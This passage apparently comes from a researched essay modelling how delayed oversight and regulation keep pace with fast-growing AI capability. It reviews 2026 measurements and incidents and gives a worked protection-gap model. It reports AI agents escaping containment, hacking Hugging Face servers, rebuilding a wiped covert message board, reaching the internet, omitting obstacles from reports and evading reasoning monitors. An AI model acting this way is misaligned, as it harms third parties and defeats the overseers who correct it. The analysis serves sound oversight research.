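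Gan's model includes a delayed correction, but it cannot oscillate because the game ends after the leader detects a violation and restarts once. Competing firms face a similar problem of trust. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to approach a safety threshold that rises over time. The firms can race forever when the risk of disaster is low. A high risk rules this out, but hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to hold back.

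### Delay inside AI research

So far, the delay has been in the response to AI. AI research has delays of its own, since a new system can't help to build its successor until its developers have trained and deployed it. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, start from a standard equation for AI that improves itself:

A′ = c · A^(1 + ε)

Here A is the quality of AI software, c is a constant, and ε is positive if the gains from a larger AI workforce outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. When ε is positive, A becomes infinite at a finite date, a sign that the equation has broken down by then. With an illustrative ε of 0.39 and capability that initially doubles about every 4.5 months, that date is 17 months away.

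They then let AI contribute to research only after a fixed deployment time D, and prove that AI capability A never becomes infinite, however short D is. If deployment takes three months, the AI that will do research over the next three months already exists and has finite capability. It can therefore make only finite progress in that period, and the same holds for every later period.

Growth is still faster than exponential. With a three-month delay, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so a thousandfold improvement becomes a millionfold one in that time. Because the delay is in a reinforcing loop, it only slows growth and cannot make capability overshoot a limit or oscillate around it.

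The theorem requires every improvement to pass through the delay, so it does not cover any channel by which AI speeds up research immediately. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a fixed delay and adds that infinite growth becomes possible again if the delay shrinks towards zero quickly enough. AI that automates its own testing and deployment might shorten the delay in this way, although some steps, such as building data centres, would be hard to speed up.

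A slower feedback loop gives regulators more time to respond, but it also makes growth harder to recognise. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a small gain in research ability fades if the feedback strength is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. The delay in the loop determines how quickly this growth becomes visible, but does not change the threshold. If everything except the delay is fast, a gain is multiplied by the feedback strength once per delay. At a strength of 1.2, it takes 11 months to double with a three-month delay and 23 months with a six-month delay.

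A government could impose a research delay deliberately. Gan simulates a rule that allows laboratories to do AI research only with a model from some months earlier. Counting only the leader, the rule lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 68 per cent. With an unrestrained follower, it raises the global probability from 80 to 87 per cent, because it slows the leader late, when capability is already high and the follower can catch up.

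### Oversight that has to keep pace

Some restraint consists of continuous checking, and the amount to check grows with AI. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) models the workload of human reviewers as growing by a fixed percentage each year. If the workload doubles annually and reviewers can handle four times the present load, they reach capacity in two years. Doubling the number of reviewers gains only one more year. Oversight can last only if capacity grows as fast as the workload, so the number of human reviewers would have to grow as fast as the output of AI.

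Li and colleagues model laboratories that divert AI labour from capability research to safety. In the version without a deployment delay, diverting a constant share only postpones the date when growth becomes infinite. To reduce growth to an ordinary exponential, the diverted share must rise with capability, reaching 47 per cent when capability is ten times its starting level and 85 per cent at a thousand times. Whether oversight keeps up in the long run then depends mainly on how productive oversight research is, and only in a borderline case on the size of the fixed share it receives.

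*Dynamical models of AI governability*, from the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI, gives the most detailed account of a race between AI and oversight. The paper's model divides the AI labour that builds future AI into cooperative and uncooperative work, and assumes that each kind tends to reproduce itself. Cooperative work also produces some uncooperative AI by accident. Developers find misbehaviour, document it and then fix it, and only the fixes reduce the uncooperative share.

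The delay between documenting a problem and fixing it is a lag, because developers fix a constant proportion of the outstanding problems per unit of time. The model measures time by the growth of AI labour instead of by the calendar. At the central settings, with AI labour doubling 2.4 times a year, an average fix takes a little under six months. The uncooperative share starts at 5 per cent, passes EleutherAI's high-risk threshold of 10 per cent, and settles near 25 per cent. It would stay just below 10 per cent if accidental production were half as large, or if detection and repair were three to six times as effective.

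The model does not include late overreaction, because the effort put into oversight does not rise when developers see more misbehaviour. EleutherAI lists this missing policy response among the model's limitations. It describes failure as generally smooth, but acknowledges that this is partly because the settings are held constant. A public scandal or a sudden law could make the path much more uneven. EleutherAI also assumes that all current misbehaviour can reproduce itself, which it admits is not yet true and which makes the forecast more pessimistic.

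If the damage can't be undone, a faster response may not help. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) model attackers and defenders who both use AI that keeps improving. Detection loses value as attackers advance, so defenders have to keep rebuilding it. Removing a dangerous function protects against attackers however capable they become. The two Federal Reserve economists, writing in a personal capacity, conclude that faster AI progress strengthens the case for prevention. Their proof assumes that nobody can review an irreversible action in time to stop it. A short delay is still valuable where such review is possible.

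### Public trust and national rivalry

A political response also depends on how people react to accidents and scandals. Lai, Liang and Huang (2026), in *Stability of AI Governance Systems*, model trust in the AI that governments use. People adjust their trust in response to other people and to controversies, but also drift back towards their original views. The intensity of controversy depends in turn on past controversies and past trust, with older events counting for less. High trust can increase controversy in this model because it draws more attention to failures.

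In a version of the model with one person, a longer memory of controversy can turn shrinking swings into growing ones. Suppose controversy lowers trust, and 80 per cent of any change in trust carries over to the next period. Suppose also that the effect of trust on controversy multiplied by the effect of controversy on trust is 0.3. If 70 per cent of any change in controversy carries over, the swings after a scandal shrink. If 90 per cent carries over, they grow. The swings stay the same size when 0.8 times the carry-over of controversy, plus 0.3, equals 1. A long public memory therefore acts much like a lag in the response.

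Lai and colleagues prove a general version of this boundary and find that longer memory narrows the range in which trust recovers. A society's level of trust alone does not determine whether it is stable. Their model includes neither AI capability nor a regulator, and they have not yet estimated its parameters from data. It could represent public mood within a larger model, but it does not predict how far AI would advance while that mood changed.

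Restraint can also come from shortages. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) presents a causal-loop diagram, which shows which quantities raise or lower which others, for countries competing to build AI. In the diagram, growth creates a need for chips, electricity, water and skilled workers. Each shortage prompts investment, which adds capacity only after a delay that varies by resource. Rival countries can worsen the shortages by attacking data centres or cutting off supplies.

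They expect AI capability to follow an S-shaped curve as resources run short, but have not yet simulated the diagram. Its structure would also allow countries to build too much if, like players of the beer game, they keep ordering power stations and chips while earlier orders are still on their way.

### Where each model puts the delay

| Model | What grows | What restrains it | Where the delay sits | Result |
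|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petillo and colleagues, full model | AI capability | Regulation driven by public grievance | Each step from capability to regulation | Pressure arrives late and weakened; no sensitivity analysis yet |
| Their small model, with a delay added | AI capability | Restraint proportional to the gap | The growth of restraint | Settles only if c exceeds a and the delay is below the critical delay |
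| Gan | Computing power during a pause | Monitoring and the threat to restart | Detecting and answering a secret advance | Catch-up time falls from 12 to 5.7 months in two years |
| Li and colleagues | AI capability | Nothing political in the delayed version | Deployment of AI within research | Faster than exponential, but never infinite |
| *Flow-by-Flow* | Work for reviewers | Review capacity | None in the growth formula | Capacity runs out unless it grows as fast |
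| EleutherAI | AI labour | Detection and repair | Between documenting and fixing | Uncooperative share settles near 25% |
| Nagaraj and Lee | Attackers' and defenders' capability | Prevention and detection | Rebuilding detection as attackers improve | Prevention lasts; detection loses value |
| Lai and colleagues | Controversy | People's return to their original views | Memory of past events | Recovery, or a growing departure that may oscillate |
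| Clancy and Naugle | National AI capacity | Shortages and rival countries | Adding new capacity | S-shaped growth expected, not simulated |
| Itkin | Rule-breaking | Punishment | The regulator's alarm signal | Swings beyond a critical delay |

Only the full model by Petillo and colleagues combines growing AI capability, public reaction and regulation in one feedback loop, and its settings come largely from their judgement. Itkin tested a late regulator much more systematically, but his model has no growing technology. The share of rule-breakers in his model has an upper limit. AI capability has no such limit and could outgrow a government's limited capacity to restrain it, so a late enough response could fail during the first oscillation.

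## The record of AI oversight so far

Petillo and colleagues had to guess most of the growth rates and delays in their model, but by late 2026 some of them had been measured. Several groups track how fast AI capability grows, and accounts of a series of security incidents at AI companies give the dates when people noticed a problem, told others and acted. These dates show one fairly clear overshoot, at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Restraints on AI also tightened and loosened several times during the year, but the record doesn't support calling this an oscillation.

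### How fast capability grows

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of AI progress. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long these people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. By METR's January 2026 figures, this horizon had doubled about every six and a half months since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. In May, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, estimated that the stricter 80 per cent horizon was doubling every 4.2 months.

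Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into one index. The leading score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024 in Epoch's version and by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 in OpenAI's internal version, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Naam's rule of thumb, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. The table uses this rule to convert the index's rise into doubling times. The last column multiplies each doubling time by 1.44 to give the upper limit on the delay for a proportional response.

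| Measure | Doubling time (months) | Upper limit on the delay (months) |
|---|---|---|
| METR, 50% horizon since 2019 | 6.4 | 9.3 |
| METR, 50% horizon since 2024 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| UK AI Security Institute, 80% horizon | 4.2 | 6.1 |
| Epoch's index, converted | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| OpenAI's version of the index, converted | 3.7 | 5.3 |

These doubling times depend little on how METR measures the time people take on tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed attempts and uncertain human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons themselves are much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

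Whether the pace is still changing is harder to settle. Early in 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and expected the pace to slow again in 2026 or 2027. METR's later review of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, pointed the other way. Anthropic's own index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

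METR attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but considered that share very uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites economists who think increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. If the pace of AI progress doubled, the limits in the last column would halve.

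Naam's main objection is that test tasks are tidier than real work. He estimates that, on research tasks inside the companies, AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time when tasks are about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes long at Google. Horizons estimated from the index are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

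OpenAI's data show faster growth at lower success rates. *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the company's agents, AI systems that carry out many steps by themselves. From March to October, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than they had in March on tasks half as long. The length of task they could complete 23 per cent of the time more than doubled in those seven months. OpenAI warns that some of the gain may come from staff changing which tasks they gave the agents.

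### Why twice the task length is not twice the danger

Doubling the length of a task doesn't increase its difficulty by a fixed amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty for AI barely changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues more broadly that test scores can rank models but can't show how many times better one is than another.

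Danger also depends on how many attempts a model gets before anyone stops it. If an attack succeeds 1 per cent of the time, ten independent attempts have a 10 per cent chance of at least one success. Doubling the success rate raises that chance to 18 per cent. With 300 attempts, the chance is 95 per cent, and doubling the success rate raises it only to 99.8 per cent.

The measures also cover a narrow range of skills. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time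 Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Poor judgement probably limits some dangers more than others. It would hold back an AI that had to choose its own research directions, but an AI that breaks into computers depends less on judgement because it can usually tell at once whether it has succeeded.

Oversight is concerned with the protection gap, the difference between AI capability and the safeguards that match it, on a common scale. This gap can widen while capability stays the same. In September 2026, a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The model didn't have to become more capable to do this, because the safeguard was already faulty. No one has measured the gap's doubling time because there is no agreed scale for comparing capability with safeguards.

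### From incident to response

The best-documented incident is the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and exchanged messages between runs that were supposed to stay separate. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Can Say No?* that engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

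By then the agents had attacked Hugging Face, running their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloading four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI identified its own models as responsible. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* describe this sequence.

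| Event | Detection | Disclosure | Decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised traffic among OpenAI's agents, May 2026 | Seen in May, understood in July | 5 August, for the agents' message board | OpenAI rebuilds the service and wipes the board | Agents build a new board within days |
| Attack on Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face within days; OpenAI traces it on 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Two-week pause in some training, announced 18 August | Largest planned training run starts again on 28 August |
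| Claude models break into outside systems during tests, from April | After OpenAI's disclosure in July | 30 July | Anthropic halts outside security tests, announced 31 August | Some riskier training stops for several weeks |
| Access to a Medicare portal, June | – | September | – | – |
| OpenAI research model reaches the internet, 20 September | – | By 25 September | Pause in training the most capable models | Training resumes on 1 October, disclosed 23 October |
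| EU AI Act | – | – | Proposed April 2021, adopted 2024 | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models from August 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | – | – | Signed in 2026 | Audits from 2028 |

Within the companies, noticing and understanding a problem often took longest. OpenAI needed about two months to understand the May traffic, but it paused training almost as soon as it discovered the September escape. Anthropic found its own break-ins only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search roughly 141,000 records of earlier tests. The oldest of those tests dated from April, so that discovery took about three months, and it would evidently have taken longer without OpenAI's disclosure.

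People outside the companies learn even later. The Medicare access became public about three months after it happened. OpenAI resumed training and disclosed this 22 days later, so anyone relying on its public statements would have believed in the meantime that training had stopped. The Indian Express reports that METR's review of Anthropic covered models that had finished training between July and October but that Anthropic had still not released in early November. A government that judges capability by the models on sale is therefore using information that is months old.

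Independent reviews have limits too. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published an analysis of the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That excluded the May traffic, which would show more about the delay in understanding the problem.

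Legislatures work on a much longer timescale. More than five years passed between the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act and its power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The 2021 proposal contained no such rules, and legislators added them after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The power to enforce them began about 44 months after that release. Over a slightly shorter period, METR's 50 per cent horizon doubled about eight times, from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March 2026.

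The companies' delays are short enough for a correction to work in principle, though not by a comfortable margin. The limits in the first table range from roughly four to nine months, and the three months between the May traffic and the August announcement would use up most of the shortest one. Legislation takes at least four times as long as the longest limit, so a legislature that passed a new law for each new level of capability could not keep up.

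But a legislature goes through most of this delay only once. Now that the EU rules apply, the Commission can act against a new model without new legislation, so the remaining delay is the time it takes to investigate and enforce. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices reach a level fixed in advance. Such a rule may take years to agree on, but it can then take effect within seconds. It stops helping when the technology changes in ways it doesn't cover, as happened to the AI Act's first draft before it became law.

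### Overshoot at OpenAI

By May 2026 at the latest, OpenAI's agents could do things that its containment could not prevent, and the company corrected this only after the agents had attacked another firm. This was an overshoot, and the first correction failed. OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents had been using and wiped their message board, but the agents built a new board within days of tests restarting.

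Delay plausibly caused at least part of the harm. If engineers had understood the May traffic immediately, they would have had several weeks to close the agents' routes out before the July attack. But that might not have been enough, because nobody knew about some of the weaknesses. During the September pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its test environments, and the agents found new software flaws and misconfigured services that let them reach the live internet (ANI, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

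One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Its developers had fixed the root cause in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but released no new version at the time, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A security team that counted this fix as done would have been wrong for months. That is the opposite of the error most players made in the beer game.

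It is unclear how far the September overhaul closed the gap. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported several further vulnerabilities they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the repairs.

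The damage was limited, and Hugging Face recovered. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. None of this resembles collapse, since nothing suggests that it damaged the institutions or skills needed for later correction.

### Tightening and loosening in 2026

The next table lists ten of the main changes in order. A change counts as tighter if it restrained AI development or use, and looser if it relaxed or postponed a restraint.

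| Date in 2026 | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause development if safeguards are inadequate | Looser |
| 27 July | The EU postpones its duties for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028 | Looser |
| 2 August | EU enforcement powers over general-purpose models begin | Tighter |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | Tighter |
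| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest planned training run | Looser |
| 20 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Tighter |
| Late September | OpenAI holds back its GPT-6.1 Astra model | Tighter |
| 29 September | President Trump and six technology companies sign a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits | Tighter, but voluntary |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training | Looser |
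| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra | Looser |

The last two changes did not restore the earlier conditions. OpenAI resumed training only after cutting off its models' internet access and repairing the flaws it had found. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI released the successor about seven weeks later.

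That successor, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has more safeguards than any earlier OpenAI model but is also more capable. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI calling it the first model it has released that reaches the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. It was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. Thezvi takes similar scores from a more capable model to mean that safety is falling behind capability. That may be right, but the size of any shortfall is unknown because there is no common scale for capability and safeguards.

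Information made public in November gave reasons for tighter restraint. On 5 November, METR published its estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that Anthropic had apparently already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. OpenAI released its new model twelve days after the METR report, although a response proportional to the pace of progress would have been tighter restraint.

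### Is this an oscillation?

An oscillation caused by late correction needs a single quantity that swings, responses based on out-of-date information, and a period that depends on the delay. The table above doesn't meet the first condition, because it mixes company policies, European deadlines and a voluntary agreement. Its ten changes reverse direction four times, which is about what chance would produce, since ten coin tosses average 4.5 reversals.

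OpenAI's training is a better candidate for oscillation, since the company stopped some or all of it twice and restarted it twice. But these pauses were too short to make capability swing. On OpenAI's version of the index, 11 days of progress amount to about half a point, while by Naam's rule the 80 per cent horizon takes five points to double. Restraint also seems to have risen overall, even though the pauses ended. OpenAI kept its models off the internet after the September pause, and the working time its researchers devoted to safety and alignment grew by 77 per cent between January and September, picking up significantly after the July incident.

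The evidence on outdated information is mixed. OpenAI's September pause responded to an escape that had just happened and ended after fresh tests, whereas the reservoir keeper had only old readings. The August pause is closer to the keeper's situation, because OpenAI announced it four weeks after naming its models as the attackers. Political reactions to the Medicare access are closer still, because the news was three months old when it arrived. But there is no good evidence in any of these cases that old reports led someone to keep tightening after the problem had gone.

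The timing of the pauses doesn't fit a delay-driven cycle either. OpenAI announced them 38 days apart. In the reservoir, a steady cycle lasts four times as long as the delay, so a 38-day cycle would imply a delay of nine or ten days. But the first announcement came 38 days after the attack began, and the second came within five days of the escape. Two pauses also give only one interval, which isn't enough to establish a period.

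New incidents are a simpler explanation for the pauses. Each pause followed a specific, dated security failure, much as England's winter wave of Covid-19 followed the arrival of the Alpha variant. The failures were not wholly independent of the responses, because weaknesses that OpenAI missed in August could still cause trouble in September. In that case, the earlier correction would have been too weak rather than an overshoot.

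Competition explains the restarts better than fading alarm does. Bloomberg describes a heated battle between OpenAI and Anthropic for business customers, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut. In September the heads of several leading companies agreed that the industry should slow down, but Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that each can slow only itself. They also cite an estimate that Anthropic made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August, and that capacity would be expensive to leave idle. OpenAI did repair flaws before restarting, so it did not simply give in to these pressures. But biologists in the 1970s relaxed their rules on genetic engineering as evidence accumulated that the hazard was small, whereas OpenAI resumed training when its own tests had just found new ways for agents to escape.

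Lobbying probably contributed to Europe's postponement. Many companies had asked for more time, and the European Commission justified the delay by saying that the technical standards firms needed to comply were late. Neither reason involves regulators believing that the danger had passed. Anthropic's decision in February likewise came before the summer's incidents. Its new policy allowed it to continue development if it lacked a significant lead over competitors, which again suggests that rivalry was a factor.

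A change of government can loosen rules abruptly, as when President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on his first day in office in January 2025. But a change of government can't explain the reversals of 2026, because the same administration was in office all year. The White House signed the September accord after Trump had opposed calls for a slowdown, but the accord has no legal force, so companies can choose how far to follow it.

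Legislation could still oscillate on a longer timescale. The EU took about 64 months to get from its proposal to enforcement powers over general-purpose models. A cycle four times as long would last about 21 years, so the EU would be only a quarter of the way through its first cycle, and the postponement of July 2026 would be far too early to count as the return swing.

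## A worked model of delayed restraint on AI

A one-equation model can combine growing AI capability with restraint that arrives late. It applies the reservoir keeper's delayed response to the protection gap. Unlike the simulation by Petillo and colleagues, it can be solved mostly by hand, so readers can check every number.

### The equation

Let G be the protection gap in doublings. A gap of 3 means that capability is eight times what the safeguards can handle. Capability grows by g doublings a year and safeguards grow by s. Restraint, R, is the share of capability growth that rules or voluntary limits prevent, from 0 (none) to 1 (a complete halt). The gap then changes at a rate of

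G′ = g(1 − R) − s

Restraint begins when the gap passes a trigger. To keep the algebra short, G is counted from that trigger, so G = 0 there. Governments and developers see the gap T years late and respond in proportion to the excess they see:

R(t) = k · G(t − T), limited to between 0 and 1

If k is 0.5, an observed excess of one doubling halves growth and an excess of two doublings stops it.

The main example uses g = 3, s = 1 and T = 1 year. A g of 3 means capability doubles every four months, which is close to several recent measurements. The one-year delay is longer than AI companies took to respond to the incidents of 2026 and much shorter than the EU took to legislate. The values of s and k are only illustrative.

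The model's main weakness is that it has no agreed common scale. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define a similar gap only as conceptual notation and warn that rescaling two unrelated indices to run from 0 to 1 doesn't make them comparable. A single total can also hide a missing safeguard in one area behind improvements in others.

Safety knowledge could be measured by how many times it halves the monthly chance of catastrophe, as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* does. On that scale, s is the number of halvings a year, and g is the number of times the chance would double each year without new safeguards. The paper's scenario needs 5.8 halvings to keep its most capable model under a risk ceiling. Each halving takes 2.9 months if a laboratory devotes all its computing power to safety. These figures come from forecasters' judgments, and the paper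 notes that nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these units.

### When the gap cannot fall

Suppose first that safeguards don't improve, so s = 0. Restraint can slow or stop the growth of capability, but it can't make G′ negative. The gap therefore never falls, however long the delay or however strong the response.

With k = 0.5 and no delay, the gap would level off at 2 doublings, where restraint becomes complete. With a one-year delay, it reaches 4 doublings and stays there. With k = 2 and the same delay, it stops at 3.25 doublings, compared with 0.5 without the delay. In both cases, the delay causes a permanent overshoot but no oscillation.

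The gap oscillates only if something brings it down and relaxing the rules then lets it rise again. It can come down if safeguards catch up or if AI systems are withdrawn from use. If the rules relax but nothing brings the gap down, it rises in steps. With halts and free growth alternating yearly, it rises by 3 doublings every two years.

A company that withdraws its own AI model can't withdraw other people's copies, or the knowledge that such a model is possible. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 because of concerns about misuse. *Pretrained AI Models* (Varshney, Keskar and Socher, 2019) notes that a student reportedly reproduced it with computing power from Google. He didn't release his version for verification, so the report is weak evidence that he matched the original.

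### The first peak

If safeguards grow by one doubling a year (s = 1), the gap widens by g − s = 2 doublings a year. Nobody responds until T years after the gap passes the trigger, and in that time it grows by another (g − s)T doublings.

Restraint then increases steadily, because the readings that arrive show a steadily growing excess. The gap stops widening when R reaches 1 − s/g, which is two-thirds in this example. That takes another 1/(gk) years. Over that time the rate of widening falls in a straight line from g − s to zero, so the gap grows by half as much as it would have without restraint. Adding the two stages gives

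first peak = (g − s) · (T + 1/(2gk))

The formula holds when gkT is at least 1. When gkT is smaller, readings taken after restraint began arrive before the peak, so the peak has to be calculated step by step.

For k = 0.5, the gap peaks 20 months after it passes the trigger, at 2 × (1 + 1/3), or 2.67 doublings, a little over six times its level at the trigger. The balance, where restraint exactly offsets the difference in growth, is at (1 − s/g)/k, or 1.33 doublings.

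| Response, with a one-year delay | First peak | Balance | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.25 | 3.34 | 2.67 | Swings die out within a few years |
| k = 0.5 | 2.67 | 1.33 | Swings shrink, but very slowly |
| k = 1 | 2.33 | 0.67 | Gap cycles between −0.17 and 2.30 |
| k = 2 | 2.17 | 0.33 | Gap cycles between −0.58 and 2.17 |
| On-off | 2.00 | None | Gap cycles between −1 and 2 |

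The on-off rule halts all growth when the latest reading is above the trigger and allows all growth when it is below. The gap rises to 2 doublings before the first halt takes effect. It then falls by one doubling a year, passes the trigger after two years, and keeps falling for another year because the halt is still based on old readings. Unrestrained growth brings it back to the trigger six months later, completing a 4.5-year cycle.

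Near its balance point, the model follows the reservoir equation with a gain of gk, so steady swings begin when gkT exceeds 1.57. At k = 0.5, gkT is 1.5, just below that limit. The gap eventually settles at 1.33, but first it falls to 0.67 and rises again to 1.96. After that, each swing is about an eighth smaller than the last, so the swings take about 21 years to halve in size. Growth rates would almost certainly change before then.

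A sharper response lowers the first peak but makes the later swings worse. The benefit also diminishes quickly, since no value of k can bring the peak below (g − s)T. Raising k from 1 to 2 lowers the peak by a sixth of a doubling, and acting one month sooner lowers it by the same amount without making the swings worse.

With k = 0.5 and a delay of three months instead of a year, the gap rises to 1.33 and stays there, with an overshoot too small to notice. The shorter delay also makes a sharper response safe. At k = 2, the gap would peak at 0.67 and settle at 0.33, exactly a quarter of the values for k = 0.5 and a one-year delay. With a five-year delay and k = 0.5, the first peak would be 10.7 doublings, or about 1,600 times the level at the trigger.

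Slowing growth lowers the peak more than proportionally, because the peak depends on the difference between g and s. Halving g from 3 to 1.5 reduces that difference from 2 to 0.5. At k = 2 and a one-year delay, the first peak falls from 2.17 to 0.58. A limit on growth that applies before any trouble appears would have this effect. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) argues for such limits on technologies that society can't undo, and for adjusting the permitted speed as people learn. Going slowly keeps open the option of stopping later if the technology turns out to be too dangerous.

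All the rules in the table require the same average restraint in the long run. If the gap stays within bounds, capability can grow on average only as fast as safeguards do, so average restraint must be 1 − s/g, or two-thirds. The gentle rules eventually hold restraint near that level, and the on-off rule halts growth for three years out of every 4.5. A government therefore can't lower average restraint by choosing a different k. Average restraint falls only if safeguards improve faster or growth slows for other reasons.

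### An uncertain danger level

Suppose harm becomes permanent once the gap passes some danger level. In every case in the table, the later peaks are no higher than the first, so if the gap ever passes that level, it does so on the first rise. The stability of the later swings therefore doesn't affect the chance of catastrophe, which is the chance that the danger level lies below the first peak.

The next table compares two beliefs about where that level is. Under the wide belief, the level is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 6 doublings above the trigger. Under the narrow belief, it follows a bell curve centred on 3 doublings above the trigger, with a standard deviation of 1 doubling. Neither belief is an estimate for real AI systems.

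| Delay | k | First peak | Chance of catastrophe, wide belief | Chance of catastrophe, narrow belief | Later swings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.5 | 4.67 | 78% | 95% | Persist |
| 2 years | 2 | 4.17 | 69% | 88% | Persist |
| 1 year | 0.5 | 2.67 | 44% | 37% | Shrink slowly |
| 1 year | 2 | 2.17 | 36% | 20% | Persist |
| 6 months | 0.5 | 1.67 | 28% | 9% | Shrink quickly |
| 6 months | 2 | 1.17 | 19% | 3% | Persist |
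| 3 months | 0.5 | 1.33 | 22% | 5% | Too small to notice |
| 3 months | 2 | 0.67 | 11% | 1% | Shrink slowly |

With a one-year delay, someone who cared only about catastrophe would choose k = 2 despite the endless swings, while someone who expected only reversible harm might prefer k = 0.5. At k = 0.5, shortening the delay from a year to three months halves the risk under the wide belief and cuts it by a factor of more than seven under the narrow one. A faster response can therefore be more valuable when the danger level is better known.

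A regulator could also start by setting the highest risk it will accept. In their model of AI agents in finance, Nagaraj and Lee accept a deployment only if the chance of leaving a safe operating range within a set period stays below a limit. With a limit of 10 per cent and the wide belief, the peak could be at most 0.6 doublings. An on-off rule would meet that limit with a delay of up to 3.6 months. The proportional rule with k = 0.5 would fail even with no delay, because it settles at 1.33 doublings.

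### When surviving the first peak is not enough

A society may pass the danger level long before it notices. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, compare this to a skater on thin ice, who may have time to turn back between the first crack and the break. In their model, only reaching an untried level can trigger a catastrophe, which follows after a random delay, so the planner never knows whether one has already been triggered.

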